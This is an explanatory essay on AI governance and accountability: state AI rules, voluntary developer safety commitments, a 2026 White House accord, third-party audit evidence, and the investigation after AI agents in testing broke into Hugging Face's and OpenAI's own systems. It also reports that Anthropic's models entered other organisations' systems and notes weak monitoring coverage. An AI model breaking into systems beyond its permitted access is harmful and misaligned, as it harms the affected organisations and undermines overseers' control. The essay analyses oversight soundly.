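Seeing that an organisation uses AI is also different from being able to challenge a decision it makes with AI. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of American state governments, separates the two. In the title, which borrows its terms from the Indian economist Amartya Sen, *niti* refers to formal rules and institutions, and *nyaya* to what they deliver to people.

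In their terms, a rule has "procedural visibility" if officials can use it to find out what AI the government runs, who answers for each system and what reviews each system has had. It has "public contestability" if it lets people find out that AI played a part in a decision about them, object to the result and have mistakes corrected. Procedural visibility is narrower than public visibility, because an agency can keep a complete inventory of its systems without showing it to anyone outside the government.

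For each rule or plan, Gaikwad and colleagues ask whom it affects, what harm it tracks, where a person can complain and who has the authority to correct a decision. The first two questions concern visibility, and the last two concern contestability. They also record whether the document is in effect, enacted but not yet applicable, advisory or only proposed, and whether it gives an individual a right or only gives an agency a duty. They then look for the later law, budget or contract that is supposed to enforce each commitment.

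The study covers 49 documents from 19 states, including 31 from North Carolina, and interviews with nine members of that state's AI Leadership Council. An AI model suggested labels for passages in the documents, and researchers checked them. The researchers themselves judged the legal force of each provision. The table gives their reading of four North Carolina documents as of September 2026.

| Document | What it makes visible | What it offers an affected person | Status |
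|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Use Framework (2025) | Inventories and audits of the state's AI systems | Notice from the agency, but no right to enforce it | In effect |
| Executive Order No. 24 (2025) | High-risk uses, which the state is to collect for public review | No individual complaint procedure | In effect |
| AI Roadmap (2026) | Public dashboards of high-risk uses | A feedback channel and disclosure in benefits decisions | Advisory |
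| Senate Bill 735 (2025) | Safety incidents, which developers would report to the attorney general | No individual complaint procedure | Proposed |

Gaikwad and colleagues call this pattern "visibility-first governance". The duties that let the state see its own systems were already in effect, but no document in the collection gave people an AI-specific right to challenge or correct a state decision. People who apply for public assistance can still use the ordinary appeal process, which includes hearings and court review. But someone who does not know that AI was involved has little reason to ask whether it made a mistake.

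The reasons seem partly legal and partly practical. The governor could order agencies to list their systems, but a right to sue needed a vote of the legislature. An existing office can also keep an inventory, while a complaints process needs new staff with authority. The Roadmap gives each of its 25 recommendations an owner and a date, so the state may still add the missing protections. Gaikwad and colleagues warn of "legitimacy before protection", in which inventories and published plans win public trust before people have any binding way to challenge a decision. They present this as a risk to test and do not claim to have found it.

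The findings are about one state and mostly about its own AI systems, and the researchers did not interview residents who live with those systems. The findings cannot show how frontier developers behave, but the Senate bill suggests that rules for developers can have a similar gap. The bill would require a developer to report a safety incident within 72 hours and would let the attorney general enforce the law, but it would give an injured person no complaints procedure.

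Contestability can also exist without public visibility. A benefits claimant might win a correction at a private hearing while the agency kept using the same faulty system for everyone else. Steffek sees this weakness in courts and ombudsmen when they deal with one person at a time. Gaikwad and colleagues recommend linking complaints to the inventory through a shared identifier for each system, which would help an agency notice that fifty separate complaints had the same cause. If the agency also published the number of complaints, people who had never made one could ask why it was still using the system.

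## Voluntary commitments by AI developers

Frontier AI developers have made many of their safety promises without a legal duty to make them. They gave some to governments and wrote others on their own. How far a promise makes a company accountable depends on who drafts it, who checks whether the company keeps it, who may change it and what happens if the company breaks it.

### What the companies have promised

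In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Officials had negotiated the text with company executives. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, objects that the public took no part in the process and that no legislature authorised the commitments.

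The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to let outsiders test them too, a practice known as red-teaming. They would share information about risks with governments and each other, reward people who reported flaws, and label AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's supervision. The other commitments concerned public reporting, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change. All eight were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

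The July text covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a company slightly behind its rivals could launch a new model that the text did not cover. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is more demanding than a promise to run tests because it commits the company to act on the results, although each company sets its own limit.

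Some developers had already written such frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A framework typically names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company must have in place before it releases a model with that ability. The company designs and runs the test for the ability, interprets the result and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Rost cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which compared the frameworks and found that they varied substantially and had no common threshold for a dangerous ability.

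The most recent agreement with the White House dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page accord. It is officially the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though the document also bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the text, under which each company must set up four layers of control:

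1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

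The table compares the four kinds of commitment.

| Commitment | Who wrote it | Who checks it | Who can change it | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Officials and companies | Nobody in particular | The White House changed the scope for later signatories | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | Governments and companies | Mainly the companies | Each company sets and revises its own limits | None |
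| A company's own framework | The company | The company | The company | None, unless a statute makes the framework binding |
| White House accord, 2026 | The White House and companies | An auditor and a board committee, both chosen within the company | The signatories, who are to meet regularly to set standards | None |

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept the 2023 commitments, so outside researchers tried to. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024.

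They first divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company describes its cybersecurity for the weights, whether it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and whether it limits access to the employees who need it. A company received one point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met.

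Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole group settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. The companies had promised to "protect children", which could mean stopping a model from producing abusive images or supervising how young children use a chatbot.

The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent and Google 77 percent, while Apple, which had joined about a year after most of the others, scored 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, took the top six places with an average of 74 percent. The other ten companies averaged about 40 percent.

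The companies did worst on securing model weights, where Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google met one each, for a total of 8 out of 48 possible points.

A low score does not prove that a company did nothing. Wang and colleagues used only documents the companies had chosen to publish, and just one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company might guard its weights well but not say how, since describing its defences in detail could help a thief. But each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

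The scores can also be too generous. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 percent, partly because half of them made no models that produce either and received the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

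Even an accurate score would not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, well above the later signatories, but Wang and colleagues suspect that these companies' usual practices already fitted the commitments better. A company that had always tested its models could sign, carry on as before and score well. The same question arose with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, and only a comparison with non-members showed that membership had not speeded up improvement. No such comparison exists for AI, partly because most of the leading American developers signed.

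The study shows how little anyone could find out. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to fulfil each part and which of those steps they would not have taken otherwise. They also recommend more precise wording and commitments suited to each company's business, since it makes little sense to ask a firm that develops few models to build elaborate security around its weights.

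### When a company rewrites its own promise

A company that publishes a safety framework can usually revise it without anyone else's consent. When Anthropic did this with its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, outside observers complained that the changes weakened several commitments, but none of them had a right to an answer. Rost writes that no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences, which is slightly overstated because outsiders did object.

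Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 limited that pledge to cases where the company had a significant lead over its competitors, and relied more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported the change that month under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

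Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful developer might make the world less safe if less careful ones did not pause. Suppose a developer needs six months to build the safeguards for a new model. If it is nine months ahead of its nearest rival, it can pause and still release its model first. If it is only two months ahead, the rival will have the most advanced model for the last four months of the pause, possibly with weaker safeguards. On this view, under the old pledge, Anthropic would have lost its influence over how the industry develops without preventing the danger.

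There are several objections to a commitment to pause only when the company has a significant lead. Even without such a lead, a pause keeps one dangerous model out of use, and two such models are presumably worse than one. The company also decides for itself whether its lead is significant, so an outsider can hardly show that it should have paused. And if the leading developers are all two months apart and all adopt the same rule, none of them will pause, even if they would all prefer a general pause. Rost similarly argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

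The reason for the change is plausible, but it is an argument for a joint promise or a law. The pledge to pause mattered only if pausing would be expensive, and a company that can withdraw a unilateral pledge as that situation approaches still decides for itself whether to pause. Bovens counts a voluntary undertaking as accountability only if it binds the power-holder once made, and this one did not.

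A developer can pause without having promised to, so that headline goes a little too far. Rost notes that several developers have delayed or restricted releases after their own tests. Anthropic also changed its policy openly, which is better than leaving a promise on its website and ignoring it. Critics could compare the two versions and judge the change, but they could not make the company restore the old one.

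### What has happened to the White House accord

Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord gives someone outside the company's management the job of checking. How much this achieves depends on the auditor's task. An auditor who asks whether controls are "operating as intended" judges them against the company's own intentions. For example, a developer that runs AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, might install a monitor designed to review 5 percent of their actions. If the monitor reviews 5 percent, it is operating as intended, even though nobody looks at the other 95 percent.

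The accord does not settle who may do this work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define the auditor's qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits, and one might use an auditor that had helped design the controls. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide them, but her reading of the text is correct.

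The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* treats developers' freedom to choose their auditors as an advantage because it avoids the delays and rigidity of government licensing. This is a reasonable point in a new field where few people know how to test a frontier model. But that freedom also lets a developer look for a lenient auditor, and customers who see only that an audit took place cannot tell how strict it was.

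Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. After the meeting, the White House announced the following timetable, set by the companies and the government.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
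| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. Oddly, though, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may begin work with little to audit against. The standards are also internal, and a committee of the company's own board reviews compliance. Its members may be independent of the managers, but they owe their duties to the company, which makes this internal accountability in Keohane's sense.

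The accord sets no penalty, but the Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, could punish a company that publicly made these promises and then broke them. The reasoning resembles the case against Nike, which concerned whether the company's public statements about its factories were misleading. A developer that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor would be in serious legal difficulty, but it would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", because nobody has defined the word. A company that openly withdrew from the accord or lowered its standards would probably not be deceiving anyone about its future conduct.

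Cato Institute also warns that, because the accord does not define the government's powers, officials might use unrelated tools, such as export controls, against a company they disliked and cite the accord as justification. It is unclear whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action. An undefined penalty is therefore a poor substitute for an agreed one. It might frighten a company into complying, but officials might equally impose it on a company that had kept its promises, which is close to the arbitrary punishment that Koenig-Archibugi wanted advance standards to prevent.

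The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who would decide whether to bring a case, is also one of the four leaders of the federal "Super Intelligence Force", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). President Trump created the force in October to keep the United States ahead in AI and to report within 120 days on the technology's risks and opportunities. An official can both promote and police an industry, but the two tasks will sometimes conflict.

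Competition law may limit how the companies can cooperate. The signatories are to meet regularly to agree on standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A joint promise to pause would solve the problem that Anthropic described, but such lawsuits challenge this kind of agreement between competitors.

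Other pledges overlap with the accord. In December 2026 several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, signed the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible development. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that the negotiations began after King Charles III invited the companies and others to a meeting in Scotland, and that the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the text. A "Paris call for AI safety and security" is supported by Canada, France, four other countries and ten companies, which agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go badly wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed it, and that nobody had explained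 how it would be enforced.

### Whether weak scrutiny now is better than strong scrutiny later

Rost rates voluntary commitments "failing" on accountability, the lowest of four ratings. He fails any arrangement that lacks even one of Bovens's three elements of accountability (information, debate and consequences), and he finds that voluntary commitments lack all three. Companies choose what to disclose, do not justify their decisions to any particular body, and face no penalty.

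He applied the same test to five other arrangements. American regulation of AI in medical devices received the top rating, "strong", because the regulator reviews evidence before approving a device and can order a recall. The European Union's AI Act received the second-lowest, "strained", because it relies heavily on companies assessing themselves and many member states were slow to appoint the authorities that enforce it.

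Rost rated the six cases alone, and he warns that another analyst might judge some of them differently. His claim that none of the three conditions works is too strong for the information condition. Wang and colleagues found enough in the companies' own publications to distinguish OpenAI's record from Apple's, and two developers had given a government institute access to their models. The overall rating still follows from his rules, since no outside body could impose consequences for a broken commitment.

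Rost's paper appeared in April 2026, before the accord, and the accord might improve the rating slightly. External auditors could supply better information, and a board committee could demand explanations. If the FTC proved willing to act, there would also be some consequences. By Rost's criteria, these changes could raise the accord to "strained". But a rating based on what auditors and the FTC might do would be premature, and Rost bases his criticism mainly on the company's control of every stage of the process. Under the accord, the company still controls most stages, because it chooses its auditor and sends the report to its own board.

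The best argument for voluntary commitments is speed. A legislature may argue about an AI bill for years, and even after it passes a law, officials have to write standards and hire inspectors. By Rost's own account of the AI Act, only 3 of the 27 member states had named both required authorities by early 2025, and the technical standards had been repeatedly delayed. The signatories of the White House accord, by contrast, agreed at their December meeting to hire external auditors by the end of that month, 93 days after the signing. The FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same measures, including independent evaluation, is still a bill in the US Congress.

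Voluntary commitments can also survive a change of government. The Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the commitments companies had made to the Biden White House remained in place. Voluntary commitments can be easier to adapt when models change quickly, and companies can try different methods before a legislature picks one. Rost himself acknowledges that the frontier laboratories have invested more in safety than any law required.

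The record since 2023 gives this argument limited support. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a government institute test their models, though no statute required it, and that was real scrutiny. But by the end of 2024, 17 months after the first companies signed, the other 14 companies had not documented anything similar. A quick promise is useful only if scrutiny follows it, and the auditors' work under the accord has yet to be tested.

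Voluntary commitments can be adopted quickly and made enforceable later. The signatories of the accord accept that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". If their audits show which methods work, legislators will be able to write better rules. But if legislators decide that the accord makes laws unnecessary, it will have provided some early scrutiny while preventing stronger scrutiny later. Rost's low rating is a good reason to regard voluntary commitments as temporary, though it does not show that the world would have been better off without them in the meantime.

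### The three marks

**Universality.** No voluntary commitment covers the whole field. Sixteen companies signed the 2023 commitments and only six signed the 2026 accord, and a new developer could ignore both. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might come to treat the accord as the standard of care even for companies that never signed it, but this would take lawsuits and time. People harmed by a model have no standing to demand an account under any of these commitments. The rules also vary by company, since each largely sets its own thresholds and controls.

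Voluntary commitments are weakest on **enforceability**. A developer can revise its own framework, as Anthropic did, and can leave the accord. The FTC might punish a developer for falsely claiming to comply, which gives precise promises some force, but it would be enforcing honesty more than safety. Customers and investors may also react to a broken promise, though nobody can require them to.

**Public visibility.** Voluntary commitments do best here, because the promises are public and the revisions usually are too. Evidence of whether companies keep them is much less public. Wang and colleagues had to search hundreds of documents for it and often found nothing. The accord may produce better evidence, but under its four layers the auditor's findings go to a committee of the board, with no duty to publish them.

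## Third-party audits

The White House accord relies partly on external auditors. In a third-party audit, a body outside the company checks the company's claims or practices against a standard. Clothing buyers, investors and pollution regulators have relied on such audits for decades, and their experience shows that an audit can reveal a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how it is set up.

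### The steps of an audit

Suppose a developer claims that only 30 of its employees can copy the weights of its newest model, and an auditor checks the claim. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, it can pick a firm known for leniency and drop one that proves strict. If the developer's own claim is also the standard for the audit, the developer passes as long as the number is right, even if 30 people are far too many. A published rule written by someone else might allow only ten.

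The next step is to give the auditor access to evidence. An auditor who receives only a list of 30 names learns little beyond the claim itself, while one who can search the login records and talk to any engineer may find that several contractors can also copy the weights. The auditor then writes a report, and the developer may have a right to correct errors, black out secrets or approve the whole text. The report goes to the managers, the board, a regulator or the public. If the developer has failed, someone must decide what happens next, usually the developer itself if the audit was purely private.

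| Step | Less public | More public |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment | The company picks and pays the auditor | A public body assigns the auditor and a common fund pays |
| Standard | The company's own intentions | A published standard that others wrote |
| Access | Documents that the company selects | A right to see any relevant record and question any employee |
| Editing | The company approves the text | The auditor decides, and marks what is missing |
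| Readers | Managers and the board | Anyone |
| Failure | The company decides what to do | A regulator, court or contract imposes a consequence |

An audit can be public at some steps and private at others. A government may assign the auditor but keep the report secret, or a company may choose and pay the auditor but publish the full report.

### What happens when the company pays

The best evidence about auditor payment comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Heavily polluting plants there had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement for two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size and left one under the old rules.

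For the other group, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could not reward or drop its auditor. Other engineers repeated the measurements for about a fifth of the audits. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is soot and dust. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they visited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

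Random assignment made the two groups comparable, so the new rules almost certainly caused the difference. It is less clear which rule mattered most, because the plants received them all at once. A calculation with invented figures suggests that the rules reinforce each other. Suppose an honest failing report would cost an auditor a client worth $200,000 a year for five years, or $1 million in total. If someone rechecks one report in five, the penalty for a false pass must exceed $5 million to outweigh that loss. If the client can't drop the auditor, the auditor doesn't face that loss, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

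The reform in Gujarat made audits more honest and more effective without showing them to the public. The reports went to the state's pollution regulator, which could close a plant. An equally honest report to an AI developer's board might have much less effect.

Who pays seems to affect the results of private inspections too. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits by one company, which checked whether factories in 66 countries followed codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and safety. After allowing for other differences between the factories, they found that auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. Auditors also recorded fewer when one of them had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when the team was all male.

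Nobody repeated these inspections, so the study can't show how many violations the auditors missed. A factory that pays for its own audit may also have less to hide. But the result is consistent with the one from Gujarat, where repeat measurements did show the true values. The finding about returning auditors complicates the case for having evaluators spend months inside an AI company. They would understand the company better than a visitor, but they might also become slower to criticise people they know.

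### Factories that passed before a disaster

In August 2012 the Italian firm RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits. SA8000 covers health and safety, so the auditors had grounds to fail the factory, but they applied the standard poorly.

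Audits can also miss dangers outside their scope. Before the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, auditors had visited at least two of its garment factories under a European scheme for working conditions. The scheme did not require them to assess whether the building was structurally sound, so an auditor could follow it fully and still pass a factory in a building at risk of collapse. The Bangladesh Accord, by contrast, sent engineers to inspect factory buildings.

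The Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour-rights groups, uses both disasters in *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (2019) to argue that audits protect brands better than workers. The disasters show that a buyer who sees only a certificate can't tell a thorough inspection from a careless one, or learn which dangers the inspectors didn't look for. Two cases can't establish how often audits fail, since thousands of factories pass audits and never catch fire.

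### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Most outside assessments of AI have focused on models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a broader approach in *Frontier AI Auditing*, in which auditors would check a developer's claims and also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

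The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. Auditors would look at the whole organisation, including its hardware, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. Auditors who tested only the products on sale would miss dangers elsewhere in the company, as the auditors at Rana Plaza did when they inspected the factories but not the building.

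Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much confidence a reader can place in the result. Auditors need more access at higher levels, though the amount also depends on the scope of the audit. This access can include the inner workings of models, training processes, the use of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

| Level | Access and evidence | What the auditor can judge | Is it feasible? |
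|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's word | Risks across the company as well | Yes, as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
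| AAL-4 | Enough to detect any important deception | Whether the company has misled the auditor in a way that matters | Not yet |

For the claim about 30 employees, an AAL-1 auditor might check the developer's list against its written security policy. At AAL-2, the auditor might also examine login records and interview engineers. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that nobody had forged the records. AAL-1 and AAL-2, the two levels feasible today, therefore leave room for a developer to deceive its auditor. Unlike a plain certificate, a label such as "AAL-1" would at least warn readers of this risk.

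The proposal would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American accounting firms. Reports would expire once a model or its safeguards had changed too much for the findings to hold.

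Brundage and colleagues ask only that people "urgently" explore alternatives to having the company pay for its audit. The evidence from Gujarat would justify a firmer recommendation. But Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure smoke, whereas few organisations can assess a frontier model, and their skills differ. Assigning one at random might send experts on chemical weapons to examine a company's computer security. Paying auditors from a common fund would be easier to copy, since it doesn't require them to be interchangeable.

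Some of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits. They took part as individuals, and not every author endorses every claim. This potential conflict of interest is a reason to look for independent evidence about what audits achieve, and that evidence supports the proposal's emphasis on independence.

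### Confidentiality and what people need to see

Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers. Many important details are legitimately confidential, and many others take expertise to interpret. Outsiders also have good reason to doubt companies that check their own work, and they could not tell what was missing if a developer published only what it liked.

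The argument is sound but incomplete, because people still need to see enough to judge the auditors. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the developer's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while everyone else could receive a summary or a redacted version. The public's ability to judge the auditors would then depend heavily on who does the redacting.

Some reasons for secrecy are also better than others. Test results that would help someone make a biological weapon should stay secret to protect the public. Keeping a trade secret, such as a new training method, mainly benefits the company, although investors might spend less on research if rivals could copy every result. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. She points out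 that outsiders already inspect nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also want to protect their intellectual property. Her comparison is a good argument for letting auditors see trade secrets, but not for making them public.

Indirect public accountability requires a published report to include the standard, the verdict and the reasons. The report should also state what access the auditor had, who paid, and what kind of information is missing. If the company and the auditor disagree about a passage, a neutral person could read it and decide. Trade secrets could be published after perhaps two years, when rivals may have discovered the method anyway. Instructions for making a weapon would have to stay secret for much longer.

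### METR's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist did the work. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes its terms and limitations in unusual detail.

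The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyse the data. This was a research tool and not income, so it gave them little reason to be lenient. Their need for future access was a stronger reason. According to The Indian Express, a footnote in the report acknowledges that such work depends on good working relationships with companies.

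On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and how they reasoned. None concerned whether OpenAI had met a safety standard, so this was strictly an investigation rather than an audit. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to fix the problem.

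OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from its last week. Related incidents had begun in May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Redwood's head, Buck Shlegeris, told The Indian Express that this intrusion was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging the incident's severity. METR had called for investigations into how training and deployment give rise to agents' motives, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but the agreed scope also excluded the origins of the behaviour in training.

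OpenAI first gave the investigators two days in its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They could read the agents' records only there. They received about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers as well.

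Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 records a day, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They therefore gave most of the reading to AI assistants built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the remaining 5 percent or so of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues warn that these assistants made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. They found no case of an assistant lying, but were not confident they would have noticed one.

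The extra days clearly improved the report. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said the team did not learn important facts about how the agents organised themselves until its last day. OpenAI deserves credit for the second and third invitations. But it could have chosen not to invite the investigators back, and they would then have had to publish a much poorer account or none at all.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators reserved the right to state at the top whether anything important was missing. They wrote that, apart from what the text noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, and they marked one gap about how the main model was trained and used. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft. These terms were still better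 than those of a model evaluation two months earlier. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of that evaluation.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* showed some independence from OpenAI. The 91-page report included findings that were embarrassing for the company and identified weaknesses in its own evidence, so a commenter on the forum LessWrong went too far in objecting that OpenAI's editorial control meant nobody should call it independent "in any sense". But OpenAI did have power over the investigation, because it chose the investigators, the period and the limits of their access, and could refuse them next time.

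OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The investigators had not seen it in advance and had no mandate to check it, so their work does not confirm OpenAI's account of events. The agreement did not require OpenAI to act on their findings. OpenAI announced plans to strengthen its security, but the investigators' mandate did not cover assessing those plans either.

### Evaluators inside the companies

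An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for months, while a visiting investigator has only days. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its first partner, Accenture, six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. They are also meant to verify whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the arrangement is not exclusive,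 so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

When Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as an evaluator, the two were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff. On the day Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what independence requires. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports their minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and its reward should not depend on its findings.

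Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business because it helps to sell Anthropic's products. A harsh report could embarrass Anthropic, and the sales business may tempt Accenture to soften its findings more than the evaluation fee does. Anthropic also pays for the work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. In the Gujarat experiment, the money came from a central fund. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own money. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff.

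By early October METR was also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had got into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI took until 16 November to sign agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and training data. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out many of the terms.

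| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
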